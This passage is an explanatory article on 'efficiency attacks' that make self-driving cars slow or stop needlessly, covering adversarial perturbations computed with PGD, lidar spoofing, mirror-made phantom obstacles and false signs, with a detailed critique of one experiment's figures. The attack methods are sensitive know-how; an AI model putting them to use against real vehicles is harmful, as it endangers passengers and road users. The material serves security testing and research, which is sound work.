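# Efficiency attacks on autonomous driving: how adversarial inputs slow a vehicle down, and how to test for and notice them

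## What an efficiency attack is and how a driving system chooses its speed

An efficiency attack gives a self-driving system a false input so that the vehicle stops or drives more slowly than conditions require. For example, a car may judge the road surface using a classifier, a neural network that labels each frame from the front camera as sunny, rainy or snowy. On a dry, sunny day, someone with access to the camera's output alters the pixels by computed amounts so that the classifier labels the frames snowy. The controller then calculates the highest speed at which the car could stay in its lane on snow, and slows the car to that speed. The software runs as designed, the car hits nothing, and a passer-by would think it was being driven carefully.

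Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) described this case and named the attack in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*. They contrasted it with the stability attack, in which a snowy frame is mistaken for a sunny one and the car drives too fast for the available grip. Research has mostly studied dangerous attacks like this second kind. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 papers that traced an attack's effect on the behaviour of a whole vehicle, and found that the attacks usually aimed to cause a crash. Changes in speed and sudden braking are one of several categories of outcome. Much of the vocabulary for efficiency attacks therefore comes from work on collisions.

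### From sensors to speed

A conventional driving system is a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. Perception turns the data into estimates of objects, signs, lane markings and road conditions, while localization works out where the vehicle is. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. The planner in industrial systems usually has three layers, as *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes. Route planning picks the roads. Behavioural planning picks the manoeuvre, such as cruising, stopping, changing lane or waiting at a junction. Local planning turns the manoeuvre into a trajectory, which is a series of points, and the control module works the pedals and steering to follow it.

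Several parts of this chain can limit the car's speed, and to a first approximation the car drives at the lowest of these limits. Slowing the car is therefore easier than speeding it up, since an attacker can slow it by tightening a single limit but has to loosen every limit currently holding the speed down to make it go faster.

Obstacles limit a car's speed. An object in the path makes the car brake, and an object beside the path can too if the planner calculates that there is too little room to pass. A phantom object, which the perception system detects when nothing is there, has the same effect as a real one. In one of the papers that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reviewed, attackers created phantom objects by aiming lasers at a car's lidar, and the car froze or braked suddenly.

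Signs and signals limit a car's speed through fixed rules. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on making object detectors harder to fool, uses a simulated car that slows to 5 km/h if the detector finds a stop sign in at least three frames within a short time window, two of them consecutive. A controller then halts the car before the line. The paper used this rule to test attacks on a real stop sign, where the danger is that the car fails to stop. Under the same rule, a false stop sign that lasted three frames would halt the car, while one that appeared in a single frame would have no effect.

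A car has to slow down for predicted movements as well as current ones. If the system predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in, the planner slows down to make room. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe malware that added noise to the outputs of detection, tracking and sensor fusion until a neighbouring car appeared to be moving into the victim's lane, and the victim braked hard. That attack was meant to cause a crash, but false motion can lower a car's speed in the same way in an efficiency attack.

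In the snow example, road grip limits the car's speed. In Yang and colleagues' system, each weather label stands for a range of cornering stiffness, a measure of how much sideways force the tyres produce for a given small slip angle. The controller uses this range to search for the highest speed at which it can keep the car stable in its lane.

Uncertainty also lowers speed, even when the best guess is right. The same controller plans for the whole range it receives, and a wider range includes worse roads. Yang and colleagues note that loose enough ranges degrade performance so much that the vehicle stops. In principle, then, an attacker could slow the vehicle by making the system less certain about the road, without making its best guess wrong.

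Finally, if no way forward passes the checks, the car falls back to standing still. In the controller of Yang and colleagues, the search for the highest permissible speed always has a solution because a speed of zero satisfies the constraints. Wan and colleagues suspect that commercial planners are more cautious than they need to be, since one fatal crash can do a company enormous damage. They offer this as a hypothesis, supported by scattered reports of overly cautious robotaxis rather than by measurements.

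An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one learned model that takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory, or the steering and acceleration directly. It may well have learned to slow for snow and stop signs, but it has no stop-sign rule to read and no grip estimate to log. According to *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on such models, this lack of transparency makes it hard to trace how a perturbation leads to a driving decision. There is also less earlier work to draw on. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) criticizes attacks on end-to-end models for concentrating on the steering angle and neglecting speed.

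### How an attacker computes the false input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, computed to change the model's output. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies the use of such a perturbation against a deployed model as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the input and not the training data or the model itself.

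Random noise of the same size would rarely do much. The attacker has to find the right change, and the standard way to look for it is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference method for testing robustness. Suppose that the model puts out a grip estimate $f(x)$ for an image $x$, and the attacker wants that estimate low. The search goes like this:

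1. Fix a budget, for example that no pixel may change by more than some amount $\varepsilon$.
2. Start from the original image, or from a random image within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel whether brightening it raises or lowers the grip estimate.
4. Move every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the estimate.
5. Wherever the accumulated change exceeds the budget, cut it back to the limit. This is the projection.
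6. Repeat from step 3 until the estimate stops falling, then start again from other random points and keep the best result.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x f(x^{t})\right)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ the cutting back. Mądry and colleagues have a plus sign where this has a minus, because their attacker wants to raise a classifier's error. Turning an efficiency attack into a stability attack takes the same edit: minimize the grip estimate for a slow car, maximize it for an unstable one.

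An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step where PGD takes many small ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) rates PGD as much better at finding adversarial examples, especially against models trained to resist them. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of five test images and found that the runs ended at very similar values. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their images were handwritten digits and small photographs of everyday objects, not driving scenes, so the results support using PGD to test driving systems but don't prove that it finds the worst case. If a system has survived only noise or a one-step attack, that is weak evidence that it can resist stronger attacks.

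A driving system also receives a new frame many times a second. To keep the car slow, an attacker needs a change that keeps working as the view moves, which researchers call a universal perturbation. Zhang and colleagues compute one by summing the attack objective over all frames of a driving video and searching for a single pattern that works on most of them.

What an experiment proves depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute the gradients in step 3 directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST lists black-box methods that estimate the gradient from repeated queries, as well as transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model and tries it on the target. Grey-box attacks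 assume partial knowledge. A single label is usually too coarse for vehicles, because Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that the typical paper assumes white-box access to one neural network and black-box access to the rest of the car. They doubt that outsiders could often get white-box access without a leak or a very good copy of the model. A manufacturer testing its own car already has this access, so it has little reason to test with less.

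Attacks also differ in where the false input enters. A digital attack changes the data after the sensor has produced it, as in the snow example, so outside a laboratory it needs malware or some other access to the vehicle's systems. A physical attack changes something in the world, with a sticker, a projector, a laser or an object by the kerb. The change has to work at different distances and angles, in different lighting, and despite the limits of the camera.

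An attack can be tested open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, researchers perturb recorded frames and compare the model's predictions with and without the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues work this way and call it an offline attack. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a road, the system's actions change what it receives next. An open-loop test can overstate or understate how much speed the car would lose. A wrong prediction in a few frames may disappear before the car responds, as the three-frame rule for stop signs would ensure. But a car that has stopped in front of something misleading keeps receiving the same view, so a short error can turn into a long wait that no recording would reveal. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues left out papers that never ran a driving system, citing earlier work in which successful attacks on a model failed to change what the vehicle did.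 *AD$^2$* reports that closed-loop evidence about attacks on end-to-end models is scarce.

### What counts as an efficiency attack

In an efficiency attack, the attacker aims to make a vehicle drive slower than it needs to, and the vehicle does drive slower than its baseline speed, which is the speed the same system would choose in the same scene without the attack. If $v_0$ is the baseline speed at some point on the route and $v_1$ is the speed under attack at that point, the loss there is $v_0 - v_1$. Comparing speeds at the same place is better than comparing them at the same time, because once the attacked car has fallen behind, it is on a different stretch of road than it would be in the baseline run.

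The loss comes in three grades:

- **Slower cruising.** The car keeps going and arrives late. The false snow report belongs here.
- **A needless stop.** The car brakes to a halt for no good reason and later drives on.
- **A failed trip.** The car never arrives, or arrives so late that the trip has lost its point.

Wan and colleagues coined the term "semantic denial of service" in 2022 for the two worse grades. They define it as making the behavioural planner swap a normal decision for an overly conservative one, so that the trip fails or is badly disrupted. They count emergency stops, permanent stops, and cases where the car gives up a turn or lane change that its route requires. A car that gives up a lane change can drive past its exit at full speed. Its loss $v_0 - v_1$ may be zero at every point up to the exit, so a tester who logs only speed will miss the failed trip. They call the attack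 "semantic" because the fault lies in the meaning of the decision, and the program does not crash, hang or corrupt its memory as it might in an ordinary software failure.

Making a car slow down does not count as an efficiency attack if the conditions justify the caution, no matter who created them. If someone drags a sofa into the lane, the car ought to stop. Wan and colleagues explicitly exclude this case because an obstacle directly ahead reveals no weakness in the planner. Similarly, a car should slow down if someone has poured water on a bend.

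This makes the baseline hard to define. A digital attack leaves the real scene unchanged, so the tester can run the system with and without the perturbation. A physical object changes the scene, even if it is only a cardboard box at the roadside, and some change in speed might be reasonable. Wan and colleagues therefore use common driving norms to specify in advance where an object can be without giving the planner a reason to change its decision. Their testing tool, PlanFuzz, looks for objects that meet these constraints but still change the decision. Any definition of an efficiency attack requires some judgement about where to set such constraints, and people will disagree about marginal cases, such as how close to the lane a parked bicycle can be before the vehicle should slow down.

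Over-caution without an attacker is not an efficiency attack either, although it can look identical from outside. Wan and colleagues cite a Waymo robotaxi that sat for more than ten minutes by traffic cones that were not blocking its road. Such a fault becomes a security problem when an outsider can cause it at a place and time of their choosing.

The usual notion of safety doesn't help draw these distinctions, because it classes the result of an efficiency attack as acceptable. Yang and colleagues define the safe set for each true condition as the predictions that cannot lead the controller to act dangerously. For a rainy road, the set includes "snow" but not "sunny". For a sunny road, it includes every weather label they use, since each wrong answer only makes the car more careful. A stability attack has to push the prediction out of the safe set, but an efficiency attack on a sunny day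 leaves it inside, so a test that checks only whether the prediction is in the set will pass a car that drives in sunshine as slowly as it would in snow.

### Attacks on computing time and on networks

Efficiency attacks are easily confused with latency attacks because "efficiency" in machine learning usually refers to computation. Latency attacks overload the processor so that perception delivers its results late. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploits the tracker, the component that follows objects from frame to frame. When an object disappears, the tracker keeps its record for a set number of frames, because the object may only have passed behind a lorry. SlowTrack feeds the tracker false detections that appear, vanish and reappear just before their records expire. The records accumulate, and matching takes longer. The car carries on with stale information rather than slowing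 down. The researchers measured success by the share of simulated runs that ended in a crash: about 95% according to the paper's abstract and 70% according to its introduction, compared with roughly 30% for earlier latency attacks.

*SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) carries out a latency attack physically, using a projector to cast patterns onto nearby surfaces. It reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds, and in simulators the attack led to collisions or ignored stop signs in 97% of cases on average. SlowTrack, which can alter any part of the image when used digitally, produced about a ninth of that delay when limited to a physical surface. These figures are for latency attacks, but they are a reason to be cautious about assuming that any digital result will hold on the road.

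If a car has a timer that stops it whenever perception falls too far behind, an attacker could overload the processor to cause a needless stop. This would be both a latency attack and an efficiency attack, though an unusual one. Otherwise, the two kinds of attack work differently. NIST classes latency attacks as availability breakdowns, which keep users from timely access to a service, and evasion attacks as integrity violations, which make a model give wrong answers. The false snow report is an integrity violation by mechanism, since the classifier gives a wrong answer on time, but its effect on the passenger is a loss of availability.

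Network denial of service is less closely related. The attacker floods a server or communication link until legitimate messages no longer get through, and traffic monitoring can detect the flood. A car under semantic denial of service may wait at an empty junction even with a perfect connection and an idle processor.

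## Testing a road-friction estimate: the experiment that named the attack

The false snow report comes from an experiment that Yang and colleagues presented at the American Control Conference in 2023. They mainly wanted to demonstrate a defence, a method for proving that a car will stay in its lane even if someone has tampered with its camera images. To show why a car might need one, they first attacked an undefended system, trying both to make it drive too fast and to make it drive too slowly. The slowdown results are among the few direct measurements of an efficiency attack. They are easy to misquote because the speeds in the paper's tables for this classifier fall by 2% to 11%, while one sentence in the text gives a drop of more than half.

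### How an image becomes a top speed

The classifier's label can describe the weather or the road surface. A lookup table maps the label to a range of cornering stiffness, which the controller uses to calculate a top speed.

In a bend, a tyre points slightly away from the direction in which it is travelling, and the angle between the two is the slip angle. As long as this angle is small, the sideways force is proportional to it, and the cornering stiffness $C$ is the constant of proportionality, in newtons per radian. At 100,000 N/rad, a slip of 0.01 radians (a little over half a degree) produces 1,000 newtons of sideways force. At 30,000 N/rad the same slip produces 300. Yang and colleagues give 20,000 to 120,000 as the typical span, and note that rim size and tyre pressure affect the value as well as the road. They assigned these ranges:

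| Label | Cornering stiffness (N/rad) |
|---|---|
| Sunny | 80,000–120,000 |
| Light rain | 60,000–80,000 |
| Heavy rain | 40,000–60,000 |
| Snow | 20,000–40,000 |
| Asphalt | 40,000–60,000 |
| Cobblestone | 40,000–60,000 |
| Sand | 30,000–45,000 |

The weather rows assume asphalt and the surface rows assume dry conditions, so dry asphalt appears twice, with different ranges. Comparing speeds between the weather images and the surface images is therefore unwise. Asphalt and cobblestone share a range, so an attacker gains nothing by making the classifier confuse them.

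To get from stiffness to speed, the controller uses the bicycle model, a standard simplification that merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. The model tracks how far the car is from the centre of the lane, how far its heading is off, and how fast both errors are changing. When the car drifts sideways the tyres resist, and the drift dies away at a rate whose main term is

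$$\frac{4C}{mV}$$

where $m$ is the car's mass, $V$ its speed, and $C$ the stiffness, which Yang and colleagues take to be the same front and rear. A slippery road makes the drift last longer, and so does a higher speed. If $C$ falls, lowering $V$ is the way to get the damping back.

The controller does this through an optimization problem:

$$\max_{k,\,V}\; V \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(s)\|_1 \le \lambda_{gp}, \quad k \le \bar{k}$$

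$G(s)$ measures how much of a disturbance still affects the car's position and heading after the controller has cancelled what it can. It is the product of the car's response to steering and the part of the correction that a low-pass filter blocks. The constant $\lambda_{gp}$ limits the size of this remainder. Raising the filter's gain $k$ makes the correction faster but leaves the controller less able to tolerate delays, so $k$ is capped at $\bar{k}$. The limit on $G$ has to hold for every stiffness in the range. A false label of snow is therefore effective for two reasons. The stiffness range for snow is lower than the range for sunshine, and it is also proportionally wider, extending a third either side of its midpoint compared with a fifth.

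The car can always fall back to standing still because this problem always has a solution at $V=0$. Yang and colleagues don't derive this, but the reason is easy to see from a parked car, which stays where it is however far someone turns the steering wheel. In the equations, the damping term has $V$ in its denominator, so as the speed falls the car responds to steering more and more sluggishly. The filter stays as fast as before and has ever more time to cancel a disturbance. $G$ shrinks towards zero, and at some low enough speed it meets any positive limit. (At exactly zero the model divides by zero, so standing still is really the limiting case, and the range of speeds that the controller searches has to extend down to it.)

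This helps safety, but it also helps an attacker, because the constraint sets a maximum speed and no minimum. The search returns a valid answer however low a stiffness range the attacker feeds in, so nothing triggers an error in the controller.

An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Robust Vehicle Lane Keeping Control with Networked Proactive Adaptation* (Kim, Wan and colleagues, 2020), shows how much the controller can slow a car. The researchers solved the same optimization problem for a simulated car of 1,573 kg. With an estimated stiffness of about 51,800 N/rad, which they used for rain, the controller chose 18.61 m/s. For snow, at about 23,200 N/rad, it chose 12.96 m/s, which is 30% slower. This caution is useful when the road really is snowy. On the simulated snow, a controller designed for 60,000 N/rad and 22.96 m/s kept the car stable but let it stray further from its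 lane, and a controller designed for a dry road failed to stabilize it.

The "maximum safe speed" in both papers is the highest speed that satisfies a design rule for the controller, not the physical limit of grip, and a real car might have to go slower. In the model, the sideways force keeps growing in proportion to the slip angle, whereas real tyres eventually lose grip. Kim and colleagues' test road had bends with a radius of around 30 metres. Taking one at 12.96 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of about 5.6 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide on snow.

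### The attacks and the images

With $f(x)$ as the predicted stiffness, as before, and $\delta$ as the perturbation, the stability attack looks for

$$\arg\max_{\delta} f(x+\delta)$$

and the efficiency attack for

$$\arg\min_{\delta} f(x+\delta).$$

This works as written for a model that outputs a number. A classifier outputs a label, which has no gradient, so the attacker has to work on the scores behind the labels, for example by raising the score for "snow" above the score for "sunny". Yang and colleagues ran a white-box PGD attack on their own network. They describe the goal as changing the prediction to another label, but don't specify how they chose the target label, how many steps they ran or whether they restarted the search. A model that did well against the attack may have been robust, or the search may have been too short.

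The images came from three datasets. Carla, a driving simulator, supplied 4,000 images each of sunshine, light rain and heavy rain. RTK (Road Traversing Knowledge) supplied 400 real road photographs each of asphalt, cobblestone and sand, and RobotCar supplied 2,000 real images each of sun, rain and snow. The sunny-to-snowy confusion that illustrates the attack in the paper was possible only in RobotCar, the one dataset with snow. RobotCar's single "rain" label doesn't match either of the two rain ranges in the lookup table, and the paper doesn't specify which range was used.

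The size of the perturbation is harder to pin down. Yang and colleagues call it an "adversarial radius" of $\delta = 255$ without giving a scale. Ordinary images store each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, which allows two very different readings:

- The 255 could be the total length of the perturbation, calculated as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The paper's theory measures perturbations this way. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input for networks of this type, it would allow an average change of about two thirds of one brightness level per value. Nobody would see it.
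- The 255 could be the most that any single value may change. That would be no limit at all. The attacker could swap the sunny frame for a photograph of a blizzard, and the test would reveal nothing about small perturbations.

The small budget seems much more likely. On a scale from 0 to 1, its total length is 1, which is within the range of perturbation sizes (roughly 0.5 to 2.3) for which the paper's defence offers guarantees. One classifier also kept 80% accuracy under attack, which would be odd if the attacker could redraw the whole image. But anyone repeating the test would have to ask the researchers or try both budgets.

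The speeds have no unit either. They are probably in metres per second, which Kim and colleagues used earlier for the same optimization, so the undisturbed Carla speed of 29.42 would be about 106 km/h. The percentage losses are the same in any unit.

### What the attacks did to speed and stability

Without an attack, the classifiers were right on 94% to 99% of frames and the instability score was zero throughout. "Instability" here is meant in Lyapunov's sense: a stable car that starts near the centre of its lane stays near it. Under attack, Yang and colleagues measured the following:

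| Classifier | Carla | RTK | RobotCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 98.6% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy, PGD attack | 0% | 80% | 69% |
| Speed, no attack | 29.42 | 28.45 | 28.46 |
| Speed, efficiency attack | 27.36 | 27.83 | 25.35 |
| Speed lost | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Instability, no attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instability, stability attack | 200 | 37.5 | 61.5 |

The losses are largest where the labels allow the friction estimate to fall furthest. RobotCar includes snow, which has the lowest friction range in the lookup table, and loses 11%. On Carla, the lowest label the attacker can force is heavy rain. On RTK, two of the three labels are interchangeable and the third, sand, overlaps with them, so even a perfect attack could do little. A tester who measures a small loss should therefore check how much the system would have lost with the worst label on every frame before concluding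 that it has any resistance to the attack.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a regression model, which predicts a stiffness value directly instead of choosing a label. They built it from the image-processing layers of a standard network, ResNet50, and a linear model on top, and trained it on the midpoint of each label's range, such as 100,000 for sunny. Under attack the mean squared error on Carla rose from 0.008 to 0.44, and it ended up at a similar level on the other two datasets. The speeds barely moved:

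| Regression model | Carla | RTK | RobotCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, no attack | 16.82 | 16.01 | 16.03 |
| Speed, efficiency attack | 16.32 | 15.64 | 15.04 |
| Speed lost | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| Instability, stability attack | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The regression car is oddly slow even without an attack. On the same Carla images, it drives at 16.82 and the classifier's car at 29.42, so replacing the classifier with the regression model reduces speed by 43%. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which a wider stiffness range or different controller settings could cause. Someone who measures only the loss under attack would rate the regression model as more robust, although its car is much slower without an attack. Reports of percentage loss should therefore include the baseline speed.

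### How accuracy can vanish while speed barely changes

On Carla, the attacked classifier gets every frame wrong, yet the car slows by only 7%. Accuracy counts every wrong label equally, regardless of the direction of the error or how little it affects the controller. If a classifier labels every sunny frame as light rain, its accuracy on those frames is zero, but the car slows only by the difference between its speeds for sunny weather and light rain.

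That difference seems to be small in this system. If the efficiency attack made every Carla frame register as heavy rain, 27.36 would be the speed for heavy rain, and the other two weathers would have to average about 30.4 to bring the undisturbed average to 29.42. Heavy rain would then slow the car by about a tenth. The undisturbed averages also suggest a small difference. RTK's labels all lie at or below 60,000 N/rad, while RobotCar's run from snow to sunshine, yet the two datasets average 28.45 and 28.46. The controller only searches up to a maximum speed, which the paper doesn't give. If many frames hit that maximum, different labels would lead to nearly the same speed, and an attack on the labels could do little to slow the car.

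An attack that only lowers the stiffness also can't produce 0% accuracy, because heavy-rain frames from Carla already have the lowest label and can't be pushed into a wrong one. A third of the frames should have stayed correctly classified, so the figure must come from another attack or from a selection of frames.

The instability scores suggest that the accuracy row describes the stability attack. Divided by 200, they come to 100%, 19% and 31% for the three datasets, while the shares of misclassified frames are 100%, 20% and 31%. It looks as though each misclassified frame scored 200 and each correct one zero. If so, Yang and colleagues would have left out the sunny frames, which have no faster label. If they also left heavy rain out of the efficiency attack, the right baseline for Carla is higher than 29.42 and the true loss is more than 7%. All of this is inference from a few numbers.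 A table showing the computed speed for each label, and how often the efficiency attack changed each label to each of the others, would settle the question, and anyone running this kind of test should publish one.

### The sentence that contradicts the table

Yang and colleagues write that the efficiency attack "significantly hurts the driving efficiency" and that the average speed on Carla drops "from around 28 to 13", a loss of 54%. But the table of attacked results they cite for this lists a Carla speed of 27.36. The starting speed is also off, since the table of undisturbed results lists 29.42 for Carla.

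The published version doesn't resolve the conflict. The manuscript of Yang and colleagues' conference paper, held in the US National Science Foundation's repository, contains the same tables and the same sentence. Washington University's publication record for the paper mentions no correction. *Securing Autonomous Driving*, Yang's doctoral thesis from August 2023, includes the certified-control work among its contributions, but its abstract gives no speeds.

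The table is more likely to be right. Its losses follow the order the label ranges suggest, and it is hard to see how the Carla images could produce a speed of 13 m/s. Kim and colleagues' controller chose 12.96 m/s for snow, which Carla lacks, and 18.61 m/s for a stiffness in the heavy-rain range. The sentence may be left over from an earlier draft that used different images or settings, though that is a guess. The tables may contain errors too, since the headings "velocity" and "instability" appear to be swapped in those for the defended system. The paper also cites a Ford highway dataset as the source of RobotCar, and the paper on the Oxford RobotCar dataset as the source of PGD, so an error in either the sentence or the table is believable.

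Anyone quoting the experiment should give the 7% figure and mention the conflict, and shouldn't present the drop from 28 to 13 on its own as a finding.

### What a computed speed leaves out

The test involved no driving, even in simulation. The reported speed is the maximum that the controller would allow for a given frame, and it affects the car's actual speed only where no other limit is lower. If the figures are in metres per second, the attack on Carla lowers the permitted maximum from about 106 to 98 km/h. This would not slow the car on a street with a 50 km/h limit, but on an open motorway with a 120 km/h limit, the car would slow by the full 7%.

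The test also computes a separate perturbation for each frame. On the road, an attacker would need either a universal perturbation or enough computing power inside the car to compute a new one for every frame. And the perturbation is digital, so the results don't show whether a sticker, a projector or a dirty lens could make a dry road look snowy.

A less obvious omission is whether the slowed car stays stable. Yang and colleagues report instability only for the stability attack and speed only for the efficiency attack. A slow car on a dry road is probably stable, but the controller's formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply during a successful efficiency attack. The guarantee assumes that the true stiffness lies within the range the controller receives, and a dry road's 100,000 N/rad is far outside the range for snow.

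Finally, the camera is the system's only source of information about grip. Kim and colleagues' earlier design combined weather forecasts with stiffness estimates from other vehicles and corrected the result using the car's own satellite positioning and motion sensors, so fooling one camera wouldn't have been enough. But the car's own measurements wouldn't necessarily have restored the lost speed. The design set the speed for each area in advance, on the grounds that braking on ice comes too late, and used those measurements only to retune the steering controller. Extra sensors help against an efficiency attack only if the car is allowed to speed up again when they contradict the camera.

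As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of this experiment, or a successor that attacks a grip estimate to slow a car in a closed-loop test. Such a test wouldn't need unusual equipment, because Carla can simulate the whole drive as well as supply still images. A tester could run the classifier, controller and attack together over a fixed route and compare arrival times.

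## Testing planners against phantom obstacles and harmless roadside objects

The false snow report lowered the car's top speed but gave the planner no reason to stop. An attacker can make the planner stop the car in two ways. The first is to feed it false information, such as a vehicle, stop sign or red light that isn't there, so that stopping is a sensible response. The second is to arrange a real, harmless scene that the planner's rules overreact to, such as cardboard boxes beside an empty lane. The car then stops even though perception reports the boxes correctly.

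These weaknesses need different tests. A false object affects the vehicle only if it passes every check between the sensor and the brakes, so the test has to include the whole chain. An overreaction can come from the planner alone, so a tester can find it by giving the planner accurate descriptions of invented scenes.

### How a phantom vehicle makes a car brake

Most evidence on false inputs comes from research on crash attacks, and many of those experiments end once a model has reported an object that isn't there. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences to work out what would happen next. For each class of attack, it draws an error-propagation graph, which links the attack to errors in the car's components and then to a physical consequence such as braking. Each link can carry a condition that the error must meet to spread further, based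 on how precisely the attacker controls the error, how many frames it lasts, or how close to the car it appears.

Two experts drew each graph independently and then settled their differences. Fifteen specialists, each reviewing a paper they had written or knew well, largely agreed with the results. The graphs still rest on expert judgement, and they don't give the probability that an attack will work.

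The survey's main example is lidar spoofing, in which an attacker fires laser pulses that imitate the lidar's own echoes. Several things have to go right for the attacker:

1. The lidar accepts the pulses and records points in empty space. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or mark them, which makes the echoes harder to forge.
2. The object detector takes the points for a vehicle.
3. The false report survives sensor fusion, the step that combines lidar with other sensors. The camera sees an empty road, so the lidar has to outweigh it.
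4. The phantom is close enough for the planner to brake hard.

The main difficulty is making a phantom obstacle appear close. A real vehicle a few metres away returns a dense cloud of points, while a spoofer can inject only a limited number within a narrow angle. According to the survey, creating objects less than 5 metres away is difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors.

The survey describes an easier attack that uses a moving phantom at medium range. The tracker joins the detections into a continuous path, even if the detector misses the phantom in some frames. The prediction module then extends that path until it crosses the car's own, and the planner brakes to avoid an imminent predicted collision. The attack works only if the phantom lasts. Zhang and colleagues rate an attack's continuity as high only if it reliably causes the error in every frame, and as medium at most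 if it succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames. They believe existing spoofing equipment could carry out this attack, but their own experiments tested others.

An efficiency attack might need even less, because it doesn't have to cause hard braking. If a false detection places a slow lorry 40 metres ahead, the planner may just slow to the lorry's speed. The survey's graphs end in safety-critical events, so they omit this milder case.

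The survey lists braking or stalling as a possible outcome for these classes of attack, among others:

| What the attacker uses | What goes wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Image patch in view of a camera | Phantom object | Braking |
| Laser pulses aimed at a lidar | Phantom object | Braking |
| Physical object that misleads a lidar | Phantom object | Braking |
| Forged radar signals | Phantom object | Stalling, braking or lane change |
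| Patch that distorts radar readings | Phantom object | Braking or collision |
| Patch, light or object that distorts depth estimates | Wrong distance | Braking, collision or drifting |
| Image patch that shifts an object between frames | Wrong track | Braking or collision |
| Objects that disturb a vehicle's predicted path | Wrong prediction | Braking, acceleration or lane change |
| Harmless objects that exploit planning rules | Overcautious decision | Braking |

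Attacks that hide a real object end in a collision instead.

Researchers had tested only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system with sensor fusion. Ordinary software can also stop an error from spreading. Lou and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, placed objects around a parked car to make a prediction model expect the car to move, which led to needless hard braking. Zhang and colleagues point out that this wouldn't work on Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, because Apollo doesn't predict paths for stationary objects.

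### The mirror experiment

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, went further and stopped a real car that was driving itself. They created the phantom with mirrors, which need no electronics. A lidar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, assuming that the pulse travelled in a straight line. If the pulse bounces off a mirror onto another surface and comes back the same way, the lidar measures

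$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

where $d_{LM}$ is the distance from the lidar to the mirror and $d_{MS}$ the distance from the mirror to the other surface. With a mirror 6 metres away and a wall 4 metres from the mirror, the lidar records a surface 10 metres away, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing at all.

The test car, a Kia Soul, ran Autoware, another open-source driving system, with a lidar-based detector. When the mirrors were small, the detector reported an object of unknown type with low confidence. With larger mirrors, it reported a "vehicle", at first with 65% confidence and then with 74%. The planner treated even the unknown object as an obstacle. This is reasonable, since a car shouldn't drive into objects it can't identify, but it means that an attacker doesn't need the detector to classify the phantom as a vehicle.

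The researchers then let the car drive itself towards the largest mirrors at 8 km/h. In every successful attack, the planner stopped the car for the phantom obstacle. The angle of the mirrors determined how early the phantom appeared, so the car stopped before the turn in some runs and abruptly during the turn in others. None of the nine earlier lidar studies in the researchers' comparison had tested an attack on a full driving system in a real vehicle.

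The result is less conclusive for a car that checks its lidar against a camera, a defence Yahia and colleagues propose. The attack requires lidar data to override camera data in sensor fusion, and this condition was not tested here. The phrase "every successful attack" also describes what the planner does once it receives a phantom, not how often a mirror produces one.

Yahia and colleagues designed the experiment to study safety, and they analysed braking, distances and time to collision. In their Carla simulations, a car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind hit it. To measure an efficiency attack, a tester would have to repeat the experiment, keep the simulation running after the car stops, and record whether the car ever drives on.

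### False signs and traffic lights

Most of the attacks on signs and lights in Zhang and colleagues' survey end in a "rule violation", such as driving through a stop sign. Attacks on signs and signals might also stop a car needlessly, since it has to obey them even on an empty road. The survey includes attacks that use infrared light to make a car misread a signal, which can lead to "unexpected driving decisions", a category broad enough to include a needless stop.

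These outcomes partly reflect what researchers chose to study. An attacker who can make a red light look green might also be able to make a green light look red, although success at one doesn't prove the other will work. According to the survey, researchers usually use stop signs and have explored other signs less. Speed-limit signs deserve more attention because a falsely low limit could slow a car for a long stretch without stopping it.

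The survey also lists a lack of map data as a condition for attacks on sign recognition. A map of permanent stop signs can expose an attack that hides one. It probably helps less against a false sign, because roadworks bring temporary signs that aren't on any map, and a planner can't safely ignore every unmapped sign. A false red light is even harder to catch with a map, which can record where a traffic light is but not its current colour.

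How a commercial car would respond to false signs and signals depends on how its manufacturer weighs the camera against the map, so a test should run on the complete system. It should include a false red on a real traffic light, an unmapped stop sign and a speed limit that is too low. Testing only whether the car detects real stop signs would not cover these cases.

### An empty lane that counts as blocked

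The planner can stop without good reason even if every object and sign is real. Wan and colleagues found a simple example in the code Apollo uses to decide whether a lane is passable.

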